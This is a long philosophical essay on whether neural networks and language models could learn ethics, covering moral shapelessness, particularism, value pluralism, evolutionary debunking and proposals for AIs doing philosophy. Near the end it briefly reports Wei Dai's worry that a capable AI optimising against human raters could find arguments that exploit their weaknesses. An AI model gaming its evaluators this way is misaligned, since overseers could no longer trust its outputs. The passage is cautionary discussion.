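In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that the things a moral word applies to may share nothing that anyone can state in non-moral terms, a claim known as shapelessness. A lie, a theft and a broken promise are different events, and some lies and broken promises aren't wrong. If McDowell is right, someone could study a long list of wrong actions, described without moral words, and still not know how to continue it.

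In his view, people can continue the list because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his parents. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common and still not see why they are pious. On McDowell's account, the woman on her way to lunch sees the victim's need as the fact that matters, without consulting a rule about promises and emergencies.

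Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that this would make moral learning a mystery. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases.
2. They then apply the words to new cases, and do so fairly consistently.
3. The best explanation is that the cases share a pattern, which people have picked up.
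4. So the cases do share a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

They also point out that moral judgements depend heavily on non-moral information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then hear that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she was right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original judgement. It would be strange if judgements followed the facts this closely and the facts had no pattern.

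The pattern need not be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are four games, where the first two share feature *F*₁, the middle two share *F*₂ and the last two share *F*₃. Tsu explains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say all four share the property of having *F*₁, *F*₂ or *F*₃. This property is more useful than a list of the four games because it can also apply to a fifth.

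Tsu objects that if people can learn the pattern, it should be fairly simple, yet nobody has managed to state it. Another objection is that people apply some words consistently to things that differ in nature. For example, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions.

Neural networks weaken the first objection, since they routinely use examples to learn patterns that nobody can state, such as what distinguishes photographs of dogs. The jade example is not very convincing either. The two minerals differ chemically, but both are tough stones that people can carve and polish to a similar look, so someone shown examples of "jade" would have had a pattern to learn.

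The claim that ethics is shapeless also has a weaker and a stronger version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the weaker version is that the meaning of a moral word doesn't include a non-moral pattern. Someone who knew which actions were wrong might still discover such a pattern in them. The stronger version is that no such pattern exists, and reflecting on the meanings of words can't establish that. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that moral words appear shapeless for general reasons that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, shapelessness is no special obstacle to learning ethics, because networks already learn many ordinary words that are hard to define.

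McDowell's view may even allow that a machine could learn the pattern. If wrong actions are united by how people respond to them, a network could learn the pattern from records of those responses, which fill much of the text that language models are trained on. The network would then depend on people to learn which actions belong together, as the outsider watching the dance would depend on someone who could explain it.

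### Reasons that change with their context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies that moral thought depends on principles. His main argument rests on holism about reasons, the view that a fact may count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

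Promises can work like this too. A promise to meet for lunch is a reason to go, but a promise to help with a burglary may be no reason to turn up. In the accident case, a particularist can say that the promise still counts, which is why the woman should phone her friend, but that it counts for less than the victim's need. She has learned from experience the various ways a promise can matter, so she doesn't need a principle that ranks promises below emergencies, much as a speaker of English knows the many uses of "and" without a formula that covers them all.

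Dancy replied to the pattern argument in 1999 using Eleanor Rosch's research on concepts. People are faster to recognise a robin as a bird than to recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that every bird has. On this view, someone can learn "wrong" from typical wrongs and extend it to less typical ones without finding anything common to all of them. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a shared feature, but resemblance to typical cases is itself a pattern that a network can learn.

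A simple model helps to show how much holism a learner could cope with. Describe each case by *n* features, with *xᵢ* = 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. If each feature always counts the same way, the balance of reasons is

*S* = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*,

and the action is right if *S* is positive. Holism requires extra terms, such as *wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*, in which one feature changes the effect of another. In the drug example, let *x*₁ stand for "it looks red" and *x*₂ for "I have taken the drug". The support for "it is red" is then *x*₁ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 without the drug and −1 with it.

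With 20 features, the model without holism has 21 numbers to learn. Adding a term for every pair of features brings this to 211, which is still easy to learn from examples. But if the verdict on each combination of features were unrelated to the others, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, verdicts to learn one by one. Someone who knew half of them could only guess the rest. The threat to learning is therefore unlimited holism, in which any feature might change the effect of any combination of others.

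Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a related argument against particularism. They accept holism, but argue that people could reliably judge new cases only if a limited number of considerations counted as reasons, and a limited number of circumstances changed the effect of those considerations in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliable even wise people are in unfamiliar situations. Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to a stronger view than holism, namely that no finite formula gives the right verdict from the reasons in a case.

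A trained network is a finite formula, though one with billions of numbers, so the view that Berker describes would be false if a network always judged correctly from non-moral descriptions. No network comes close to this. Delphi's success with new combinations of circumstances suggests that people's judgements of everyday cases follow a learnable pattern, but many of the descriptions it was given contained words like "abandoned" that already suggest a verdict. Particularists could also accept that such a pattern exists and deny that it is a moral principle, since nobody can tell from billions of weights why an action is wrong. Learning requires only a pattern, whether or not that pattern is a moral principle.

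### Moral knowledge as a trained skill

Paul Churchland proposed, from the late 1980s on, that people's moral knowledge is something like a trained network. A child sees many examples of sharing, lying and cruelty, and adults correct her when she misjudges them. In Churchland's account, this training divides the space of her brain's possible activations into regions, each organised around a prototype, or typical case. She judges a new situation by the prototype it comes closest to. Rules such as "don't lie" only roughly summarise this skill, and no list of them captures all of it.

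Suppose activations have only two numbers, one for how badly someone needs help and one for how firm a commitment is. Let the prototype of an emergency be (0.9, 0.2) and that of a broken promise (0.1, 0.8). The accident on the way to lunch might be (0.8, 0.4), which is a distance of 0.22 from the emergency and 0.81 from the broken promise, so the woman sees an emergency. If the victim has only a scratch, the case moves to (0.1, 0.4), which is 0.82 from the emergency and 0.40 from the broken promise, so stopping looks more like an excuse for missing lunch.

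This is compatible with the pattern argument, because the regions form a pattern. It also fits McDowell's idea that a good person sees what a situation requires, and it explains why she may be unable to give a rule for what she sees. But it does not explain how a person could find out that her prototypes are bad, since prototypes learned among people who despised a minority would be well trained too.

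Andy Clark accepted much of this account, but argued in "Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving" (1996) that Churchland had undervalued language. People with different prototypes have to live together, so they need to explain how a situation looks to them, hear how it looks to others and agree on arrangements. Stated rules help with this even if they don't accurately describe anyone's skill. The friend at the restaurant, for instance, sees only an empty chair until she hears about the accident. If the two then disagree about whether a scratch was a good enough reason, they can compare other cases and settle on a rule for next time.

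Words also help individuals resist a strong first response. Clark illustrates this with Sally Boysen's experiments on chimpanzees. A chimpanzee chose between two amounts of food and received the one it had *not* pointed to. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount, apparently unable to resist it. When numerals they had learned replaced the food, they pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. Clark argues that symbols let a thinker step back from what is in front of her, and moral rules may do the same for someone who is angry or tempted.

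Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how moral learning could work without principles, and Marcello Guarini tested the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, each with a motive or consequence such as self-defence. The network received a verdict for each training case but no principles, and it learned to classify new cases as acceptable or unacceptable with some success.

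Guarini concluded that people could classify some cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how they reclassify them. Suppose someone approves of one killing and condemns another that seems just like it. She has to find a difference that matters or change one of her verdicts, and both involve asking what generally makes a killing acceptable. A network that only turns descriptions into verdicts can't do this. His result therefore supports Clark as much as Churchland. It is modest evidence about ethics itself. Guarini supplied the verdicts, so the network's success shows only that his own judgements of these simple cases followed a pattern.

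### Queloz's argument from connected truths

Correcting a judgement by comparing it with others works best where truths support one another. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) argues that truths about values support one another much less than truths about the world do, which makes ethics harder for language models to learn.

Queloz starts from a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asked how models could learn about the world from incomplete and partly false text. Amodei said that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies don't fit in. Queloz calls this idea the systematicity of truth. It requires truths to be consistent and also coherent, meaning that some of them give reason to accept others. Unrelated statements can be consistent without being coherent in this sense.

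Queloz takes an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. An *x* stands in the left-hand square of the middle row of a three-by-three grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | | |
| *x* | | |
| | | |

The following statements are all true:

1. There is exactly one *x*.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
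6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the third square of the second row.

Suppose a learner has never come across statement 5. Statements 2 and 3 place the *x* in the second row, and statement 7 rules out the third square of that row, so the learner can still work out that the *x* isn't in the third column. If one of its sources says otherwise, the learner can reject the claim for the same reason. It could recover any of the statements about position in this way, but not statement 1, because the others don't rule out a second *x*. A learner can therefore use coherence to extend what it knows, but it needs some facts to start from.

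Coherence can also spread errors. A learner that knows Rome is in Italy can infer "Rome is in Italy or Cairo is not in Egypt", since the first half is true. If it then wrongly comes to believe that Rome is not in Italy but keeps the combined statement, it must conclude that Cairo is not in Egypt. Queloz uses this argument, which goes back to the medieval philosopher Walter Burley, to show how one falsehood can undermine any truth. A sensible learner would drop the combined statement, because it believed it only on the basis that Rome is in Italy. Queloz thinks a coherent set of false claims will eventually conflict with something well established, as a detective finds when witnesses have agreed on a false story. If two sets of claims are equally coherent, a learner can use trusted sources to choose between them. Similarly, in work on truth probes, consistency alone could not pick out the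 true statements, but labels could.

Queloz then turns to value pluralism, a view he associates especially with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. He presents it as four claims:

- **Plurality.** There are several basic values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, and none of them reduces to another.
- **Incompatibility.** These values often conflict by their nature, so that even with unlimited time and resources nobody could fully realise them all.
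- **Incommensurability.** No common unit measures what we gain and lose when we give up some of one value for another, and no general ranking settles the matter.
- **Asystematicity.** We should therefore not expect the truths about values to form one coherent system.

In the lunch example, a pluralist can say that the woman ought to keep her promise and also ought to help the victim. Her two obligations can both be real, whereas if someone holds two conflicting beliefs about where Paris is, at least one is wrong, and they should give it up when they discover the mistake. After the woman decides to help, the promise still gives her a reason to feel regret and to apologise. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would say instead that her only obligation was to do whatever was best overall, and that breaking the promise violated no further duty.

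Queloz considers the objection that science is not fully systematic either. Nancy Cartwright has argued that science is a patchwork of models, each suited to its own domain. Queloz replies that these models all describe the same material world, whereas our values come from many historical traditions and have no similar common basis. So if a language model's training text omits or distorts a moral truth, the language model has less chance of recovering it from other moral truths than it would have with a scientific truth.

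### Whether conflict between values prevents learning

Values can conflict and still form a learnable pattern, because they conflict in predictable circumstances. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Kaleido on about 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 31,000 situations people had typed into Delphi's public demo. Given "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", Kaleido can list honesty and the friend's well-being and label which of them opposes the lie. Queloz accepts that this is useful but argues that such a model still can't use coherence to correct what GPT-4 got wrong or left out.

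However, his description of moral truths as inconsistent seems too strong. "The promise is a reason to go to lunch" and "the injury is a reason to stay" can both be true, just as a flat can be both cheap and noisy. The overall verdict about what to do doesn't follow from these reasons, which is a failure of coherence, but a learner doesn't have to represent contradictory facts.

Moral truths also support one another locally. If it is wrong to poison a colleague out of envy, it is wrong to pay someone else to do it. If a doctor should not deceive a patient for money, a lawyer probably should not deceive a client for money. A model that had read about doctors but never about lawyers could infer the claim about lawyers. Queloz allows that science may be coherent only in parts, so the difference in coherence between science and ethics seems to be one of degree.

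Values can be comparable even when they are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit. Queloz cites Ruth Chang on this point. For example, people can see that a serious injury matters more than a promise to meet for lunch without measuring both on one scale. Where people can make such comparisons reliably, their verdicts form a pattern that a network could learn, so incommensurability is less of a problem than it may seem.

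### Whether networks rely on coherence

Queloz's argument also assumes that coherence is an important resource for language models, but he thinks current models use it only indirectly and to a limited extent. Training on people's ratings rewards consistent answers because raters dislike contradictions, but a model can give a consistent answer without using consistency to find it. If models learn most facts about geography from repeated statements instead of inference, they get little help from coherence there, so they lose little if ethics offers less of it.

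Networks also generalise in a way that doesn't require coherence in Queloz's sense. Leela judges an unfamiliar chess position by its similarity to others, and Delphi treated new situations much like the ones it had seen. This works if similar cases usually have similar answers, even when no answer follows logically from another. For example, you can't deduce from "sing" becoming "sang" that "ring" becomes "rang", but "rang" is a good guess. The same pattern makes "brang" a tempting wrong guess for "bring". A learner can master such a domain, but it needs more examples than it would in a coherent one and can't detect its mistakes by inference.

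The argument may become stronger as models improve. Queloz himself rejects the old view that neural networks are inherently unsuited to systematic thought in *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025). A model that writes a long chain of thought can derive a consequence from a claim, check it against other things it knows, and discard the claim if the two conflict. In mathematics, this can take a model well beyond its training text. If moral truths are as loosely connected as pluralists think, the same ability will help less in ethics, and the gap between models' performance in the two domains will widen.

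### Difficult or impossible

Queloz concludes that ethics should be harder for language models to learn to the extent that it is unsystematic. He does not claim that they can't learn it, and he allows that they may go beyond their training data in other ways. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, draws a conclusion about impossibility, but it concerns how much computation it takes to find the best action.

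Stenseke uses a salad bar to illustrate the problem. Rating each ingredient separately is quick, but sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious alone and horrible together. Being sure of the best salad therefore requires considering every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1, or about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years at one per second. The ingredients change each other's value, like the reasons in Dancy's holism. The number of possibilities grows in the same way in many ethical problems, such as choosing the best of all possible plans. From a range of such results, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

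These limits rule out only perfect performance. No person could examine a billion salads either, yet people manage to make good ones. Human moral thought faces the same limits, so they don't show that machines must do worse. They also don't show whether ethics contains a pattern, since there is a definite best salad even though finding it would take too much computation.

Ethics seems least likely to contain a learnable pattern in what Chang calls hard choices, where each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall. Queloz's example is a choice between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. He argues that even with all the facts, the person must decide for herself which considerations matter most to her. A network might predict her decision from her past choices, but it would have no general answer to learn, because two people in the same position could reasonably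 choose differently. In the lunch example, by contrast, hardly anyone thinks that leaving an injured stranger in the road to be on time is as reasonable as helping. A network that learned ethics well would therefore have to learn which questions have one right answer and which are up to the person asking.

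## Whether a learned moral pattern could amount to moral knowledge

A network that learned the whole pattern in people's moral judgements, and could predict their verdict on almost any case, would know a great deal about people but might not know what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that "values" can mean what people care about or what is ethically justified, and that observation alone reveals only what people care about. Concluding that something is wrong because most people think so is a bad argument, for the same reason that it is a bad argument to conclude that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to talk from Twitter users, made racist and misogynistic remarks after some of those users posted them.

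Knowledge also requires more than a lucky guess, so Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition matters here. A nurse who suspects an infection soon sees the blood test result. Someone who misjudges a moral case may meet people who disagree, but those people are relying on moral judgement too. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Joe Carlsmith, 2026) contrasts ethics with forecasting, where researchers can at least grade short-term predictions. Philosophers can see where a consensus forms, but they can't tell from that whether it is right.

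### What pooling judgements can correct

A network that learns from many people can be more accurate than any of them if their errors are scattered. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. With three judges and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. More judges make the effect stronger:

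| Judges | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column describes a shared bias, as when people who despise a minority judge how to treat it. Pooling their judgments entrenches that bias, although it removes errors that vary from person to person.

A learner can't tell from the votes whether the more common answer is right or wrong, because in both cases about 60 of every 100 judges give one answer and 40 give the other. Suppose the more common answer is right on four-fifths of moral questions and wrong on the rest. A single judge is then right 56% of the time and a majority of 101 judges about 79%, but adding more judges can't raise this above 80%.

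A network can find apparent inconsistencies in people's moral judgements as well as tally them. It might find, for example, that people condemn breaking a promise to a neighbour but excuse breaking the same promise to a foreigner. Deciding which of these judgements is mistaken, or whether nationality justifies the difference, takes further moral judgement.

### Intuitions as evidence

Intuitionists hold that moral intuitions are evidence about what is right. W. D. Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations that a natural science is based on. Michael Huemer defends the more general principle that if something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it unless she has grounds for doubt.

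The best argument for this view is that all justification has to start somewhere. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on eyesight or another sense, and someone who trusted no appearance until she had independently verified it would know nothing. It would be arbitrary to trust how things look but not the intuition that torturing someone for fun is wrong. Intuitionists can still discount a judgement that comes from self-interest, or from disgust that hypnosis has linked to an irrelevant word, as in Wheatley and Haidt's experiment.

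If intuitionists are right, human moral judgements are a huge body of evidence, and a network could help find the principles that explain it. Susan and Michael Anderson tried something similar on a small scale. They described particular cases by how far each option satisfied or violated certain duties, then gave a program these descriptions along with ethicists' judgements about the cases. The program inferred a general principle from them.

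Kim and colleagues object that we can't tell whether ethicists' intuitions are reliable without first identifying the right principles some other way. Once we had those principles, we would no longer need the ethicists. They add that experts often disagree and that irrelevant details sway people's intuitions. They would instead derive principles from the logic of action and use observation only to check whether an action meets the conditions those principles set.

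An intuitionist can reply that demanding a derivation would also rule out eyesight as a source of knowledge, and that a derivation convinces people only if its steps seem right to them. This is a good reply, but the comparison with eyesight is weakest on independent checks, which matter most for a machine. We can check sight against touch and measuring instruments, which tend to fail in different ways, whereas we check moral intuitions mainly against other moral intuitions, which may share the same source of error.

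It is also unclear whether a network has intuitions in Huemer's sense. If nothing seems true or false to it, its verdicts are at best a summary of how things seem to people, though someone could still learn from that summary.

### Evolution as a source of shared error

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that people's moral judgements share a source, natural selection, that has no connection to independent moral truth. She is arguing against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. She points out that people almost everywhere think they should protect their children and return favours, and that creatures with such tendencies left more descendants. If people had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill children who weren't their own.

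Realists then face a dilemma. They can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, Street argues, our judgements would match the truth only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides would reach Bermuda only by luck. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that the judgements spread because they made people act in ways that helped them reproduce. Protecting one's children has that effect whether or not one ought to do it. By contrast, it is hard to explain why noticing cliffs helped people survive without mentioning that there were cliffs.

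Street argues that careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because people can assess a value judgement only by relying on other value judgements. If natural selection distorted all of them, people would be using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements. More computing power would not help a machine that learned from such judgements. Her argument describes the worst case for pooling many people's judgements, since all humans share an evolutionary history and so could share the same distortions. A machine with values from some other source would be no better off unless that source had some connection to moral truth.

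Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain what debunking arguments establish. If you discovered that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have good reason to hold it. They also consider telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. The most ambitious version of the argument still applies, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

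Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the main objections fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers whether, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution plausibly led us towards some moral truths, since creatures tend to enjoy what helps them and suffer from what harms them. If not, realists should accept that we are badly mistaken, whatever evolution did. David Enoch makes a similar argument from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good.

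These replies assume a moral claim to defend moral judgement. That looks like defending the belief that baobabs are native to Australia by saying that, if they are, the pill led you to the truth. But any defence of eyesight also assumes that some things are as they look. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma (2011)* describes another common response, that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. Many people find it much harder to accept that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do.

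Narrower debunking arguments are more useful for a machine. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not concern for everyone's good, and others who make debunking arguments against retribution or favouritism towards our own species. A network could help by finding which judgements change with kinship, group membership or disgust. This would be evidence about how far to trust a judgement, much like the evidence Kahneman and Klein look for in the history of an expert's learning, though it would not show which answer is right. A judgement with an evolutionary explanation can still be correct, as the judgement that we should care for our children probably is.

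### If moral truth depends on people's attitudes

Street avoids the dilemma by rejecting realism. She describes a constructivist view on which something is a reason for a person to act if they would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium, that is, after bringing their judgements and principles into line with one another. People can still be wrong about their reasons, because what they think now may differ from what they would think after reflection. But on this view evolution does not lead us away from the truth, because the truth depends on attitudes that evolution shaped. Dale and Saad compare moral facts on such a view to facts about etiquette.

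A machine trained on human judgements has its best chance of moral knowledge if constructivism is true, because those judgements would then be connected to what makes moral claims true. The machine would need to predict considered judgements rather than first reactions. Researchers could get some feedback by observing how people's views change when they learn relevant facts, hear objections or compare cases.

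The main objection is that people might reach different conclusions after reflection. Allan Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants to torture others and whose values are perfectly coherent. A constructivist who ties reasons to each person's own attitudes has to say that Caligula makes no mistake about his reasons. She can reply that almost nobody is like him, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

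A machine could also influence the reflection it is supposed to predict. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI presents it. If both answers come after careful thought, observing the person won't settle which one reflects her values. The AI would need to know which ways of presenting the question are fair, and that is partly a moral judgement.

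Expressivists deny that moral judgements describe facts. A. J. Ayer held that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing disapproval, not stating something that could be true or false. Simon Blackburn developed a version that allows ordinary talk of moral truth without positing independent moral facts. For an expressivist, a network that predicts moral judgements has learned facts about people's attitudes, and there is no further truth for it to learn. On this view, people who say that the network "knows" cruelty is wrong are partly expressing their own opposition to cruelty.

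Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026), applies this view to language models. He argues that they have no attitudes of their own and instead express a statistical average of the attitudes in their training data. In his account, minority views are lost as noise in that average, and training on people's ratings makes this worse. He also claims that a language model cannot track moral truth because its architecture only lets it manipulate symbols.

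That last claim is too broad. Othello-GPT received only symbols, yet it developed a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Learning only from symbols therefore doesn't rule out finding moral truths, though this example doesn't show that a language model can find them. "Average" is also inaccurate, since a model can describe the views of many different groups when asked. Dogkas could reply that most users will see only the default answer, which can hide disagreement as Delphi's verdicts did. His worry about minority views applies whichever of these philosophical theories is correct.

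### A ladder of evaluators

Some writers think AI could go beyond reproducing human opinion. One is Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The figure is his personal judgement. He thinks AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they don't find them.

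Bentham's Bulldog argues partly by analogy with humans. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, but it produced a general intelligence that lets them know things they can't directly check, such as that stars continue to exist after moving beyond the observable universe. A commenter on Forethought's site objects that we believe in those stars because of a well-supported physical theory. The analogy would be stronger if moral beliefs had similar support. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent without correcting mistaken starting points, which is close to Street's point about contaminated tools.

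In one method he describes, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on evaluators being able to recognise better philosophy than they could produce, as a reader can see that a book is brilliant without being able to write it. Even if each step had a 95% chance of rewarding better reasoning rather than something that resembled it, the chance that ten steps all did so would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

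Wei Dai, a writer on AI with a background in cryptography, doubts that people can reliably recognise good philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares AI-generated philosophy to the malformed hands that image generators were then producing. Developers get quick feedback on hands because anyone can spot a sixth finger, and they can collect more pictures of hands. They have neither advantage in philosophy, where nobody has a clear account of what good work is. He later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, which fits his explanation.

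In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he adds that human evaluation becomes unsafe when a very capable system optimises against it, because searching millions of arguments for the one evaluators will rate highest may turn up one that exploits their weaknesses. Critics of his post on hands reply that this is a general problem with training on ratings, and that people would not hand power to AIs they knew were bad at philosophy. Wei Dai answers that people may not notice, and that a society can usually recover from a bad economic policy but perhaps not from permanently adopting the wrong values.

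Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several AIs and trusting the conclusions they converge on. But they may converge because they learned from the same people, as with models that agree about objects. He admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case better reasoning alone would not settle who is right.

### Testing ways of reasoning on checkable questions

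Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising proposal may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones moral questions.

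The plan provides feedback on methods, though no feedback is available on moral conclusions. It looks more promising if Timothy Williamson is right that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out this view. If it is correct, methods that work in other sciences might also work in ethics.

However, the test can't distinguish between methods that differ only on moral questions. Two AIs that reason identically about physics and mathematics will get the same score, even if one treats animal suffering as important and the other ignores it. Truth probes had a similar problem, because many features satisfied the same consistency test.

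In the discussion on Forethought's site, one commenter suggests also testing the AIs on moral questions where people are confident of the answer. This would exclude an AI that approved of slavery, but the test would again depend on human labels and on any errors that people share. Another wants people to examine whether the AIs' basic principles are plausible in themselves. That seems sensible, though it also relies on human judgement.

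In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai asks why so few people work on how to do philosophy well. A commenter replies that good philosophy needs regular contact with reality, because people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without it. Wei Dai asks which philosophical questions such contact would clarify. One partial answer is that many moral errors rest on factual ones. For example, defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people could not look after themselves, which evidence can refute. An AI that tested the factual claims behind a moral view could correct some moral errors without first settling what makes a moral claim true.

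### Moral patterns that nobody has noticed

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) proposes that suitably designed AI systems could find "moral meta-patterns", structures common to many ethical traditions that people have missed. To separate these from mere correlations, the paper requires that a pattern appear in different cultures, be coherent, apply to new cases and remain stable over time. The pattern should also withstand difficult counterexamples and predict how moral views will develop.

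These criteria would identify widespread patterns in moral opinion, but such patterns can be mistaken. The subordination of women appeared in many cultures, lasted for millennia and came with elaborate justifications. Predicting how opinion will change doesn't solve the problem, because societies can change for the worse. Zgliczyński-Cuber could reply that subordination fails the counterexample test because people find some cases of it plainly unjust, but that reply relies on their moral intuitions about those cases. He acknowledges that verification is a serious problem, and his proposal is a hypothesis about future systems.

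More modestly, AI could suggest moral hypotheses. People would not have to trust the machine, because they would assess each suggestion on its merits, just as a mathematician can check a proof whoever wrote it. However, a suggestion that corrected a shared error might look wrong to everyone. Still, people can sometimes see the point of an idea they would never have had themselves, as grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's moves. In ethics there is no game result to confirm the idea, so people would have to rely on the arguments for it and guard against those that are persuasive but unsound.

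### Philosophy that may be specific to humans

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doesn't assume that there are independent moral truths to discover. He thinks of philosophy partly as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people with firm views about cruelty may still have to work out whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no objectively correct way to extend their views, but they can still care about extending them in their own way. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection.

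He distinguishes being able to extend concepts as people would from being disposed to do so. A very capable AI will probably know how people would extend their concepts, but it might extend its own differently. If human ethics depends on contingent features of human psychology, greater intelligence won't automatically lead an AI to the same conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because he thinks enough philosophical skill may let an AI see which moral theories are true.

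Wei Dai objects that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much about it. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce every tradition or find some compromise, and he finds none of these acceptable. He also points out that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, which would give a network's training data another shared bias. He hopes for an account of how to do philosophy convincing enough for everyone to accept.

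Carlsmith accepts that different people might reflect differently, and compares this to the familiar problem of deciding whose values an AI should follow. He doesn't think an AI must match human reflection exactly, as long as it behaves safely in the cases that matter. Recognising most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, takes no sophisticated philosophy. This is a reasonable answer about safety, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's objection as it applies to hard moral questions, on which traditions disagree most.

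### Whether a system without feelings could know that pain is bad

Someone who burns her hand doesn't need an argument to see that pain is bad, so an AI that feels nothing may lack evidence that almost every person has. Bentham's Bulldog raises this worry and replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if moral understanding requires consciousness, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

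His first reply is plausible within limits. The few people born unable to feel pain can still know that hurting others is wrong, because they hear what pain is like and see what people do to avoid it. An AI could have the same kind of second-hand evidence, but it might do worse on cases that people seldom describe, such as how one unusual sensation compares with another. The text-only models that Xu and colleagues tested had trouble matching people's ratings of sensory experience, though newer models may do better.

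Whether second-hand evidence is enough also depends on what a moral judgement is. Street argues that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's own attitudes, and an AI could learn about those from what people say and do. A realist might answer that disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain, so pain can still be bad whatever anyone believes about it. On both views, the AI needs to know about the creature that suffers, but doesn't obviously need to suffer itself. An expressivist has more reason for doubt, because she thinks that judging pain to be bad involves being against it, which means a system with no attitudes couldn't make that judgement even if it could describe it.

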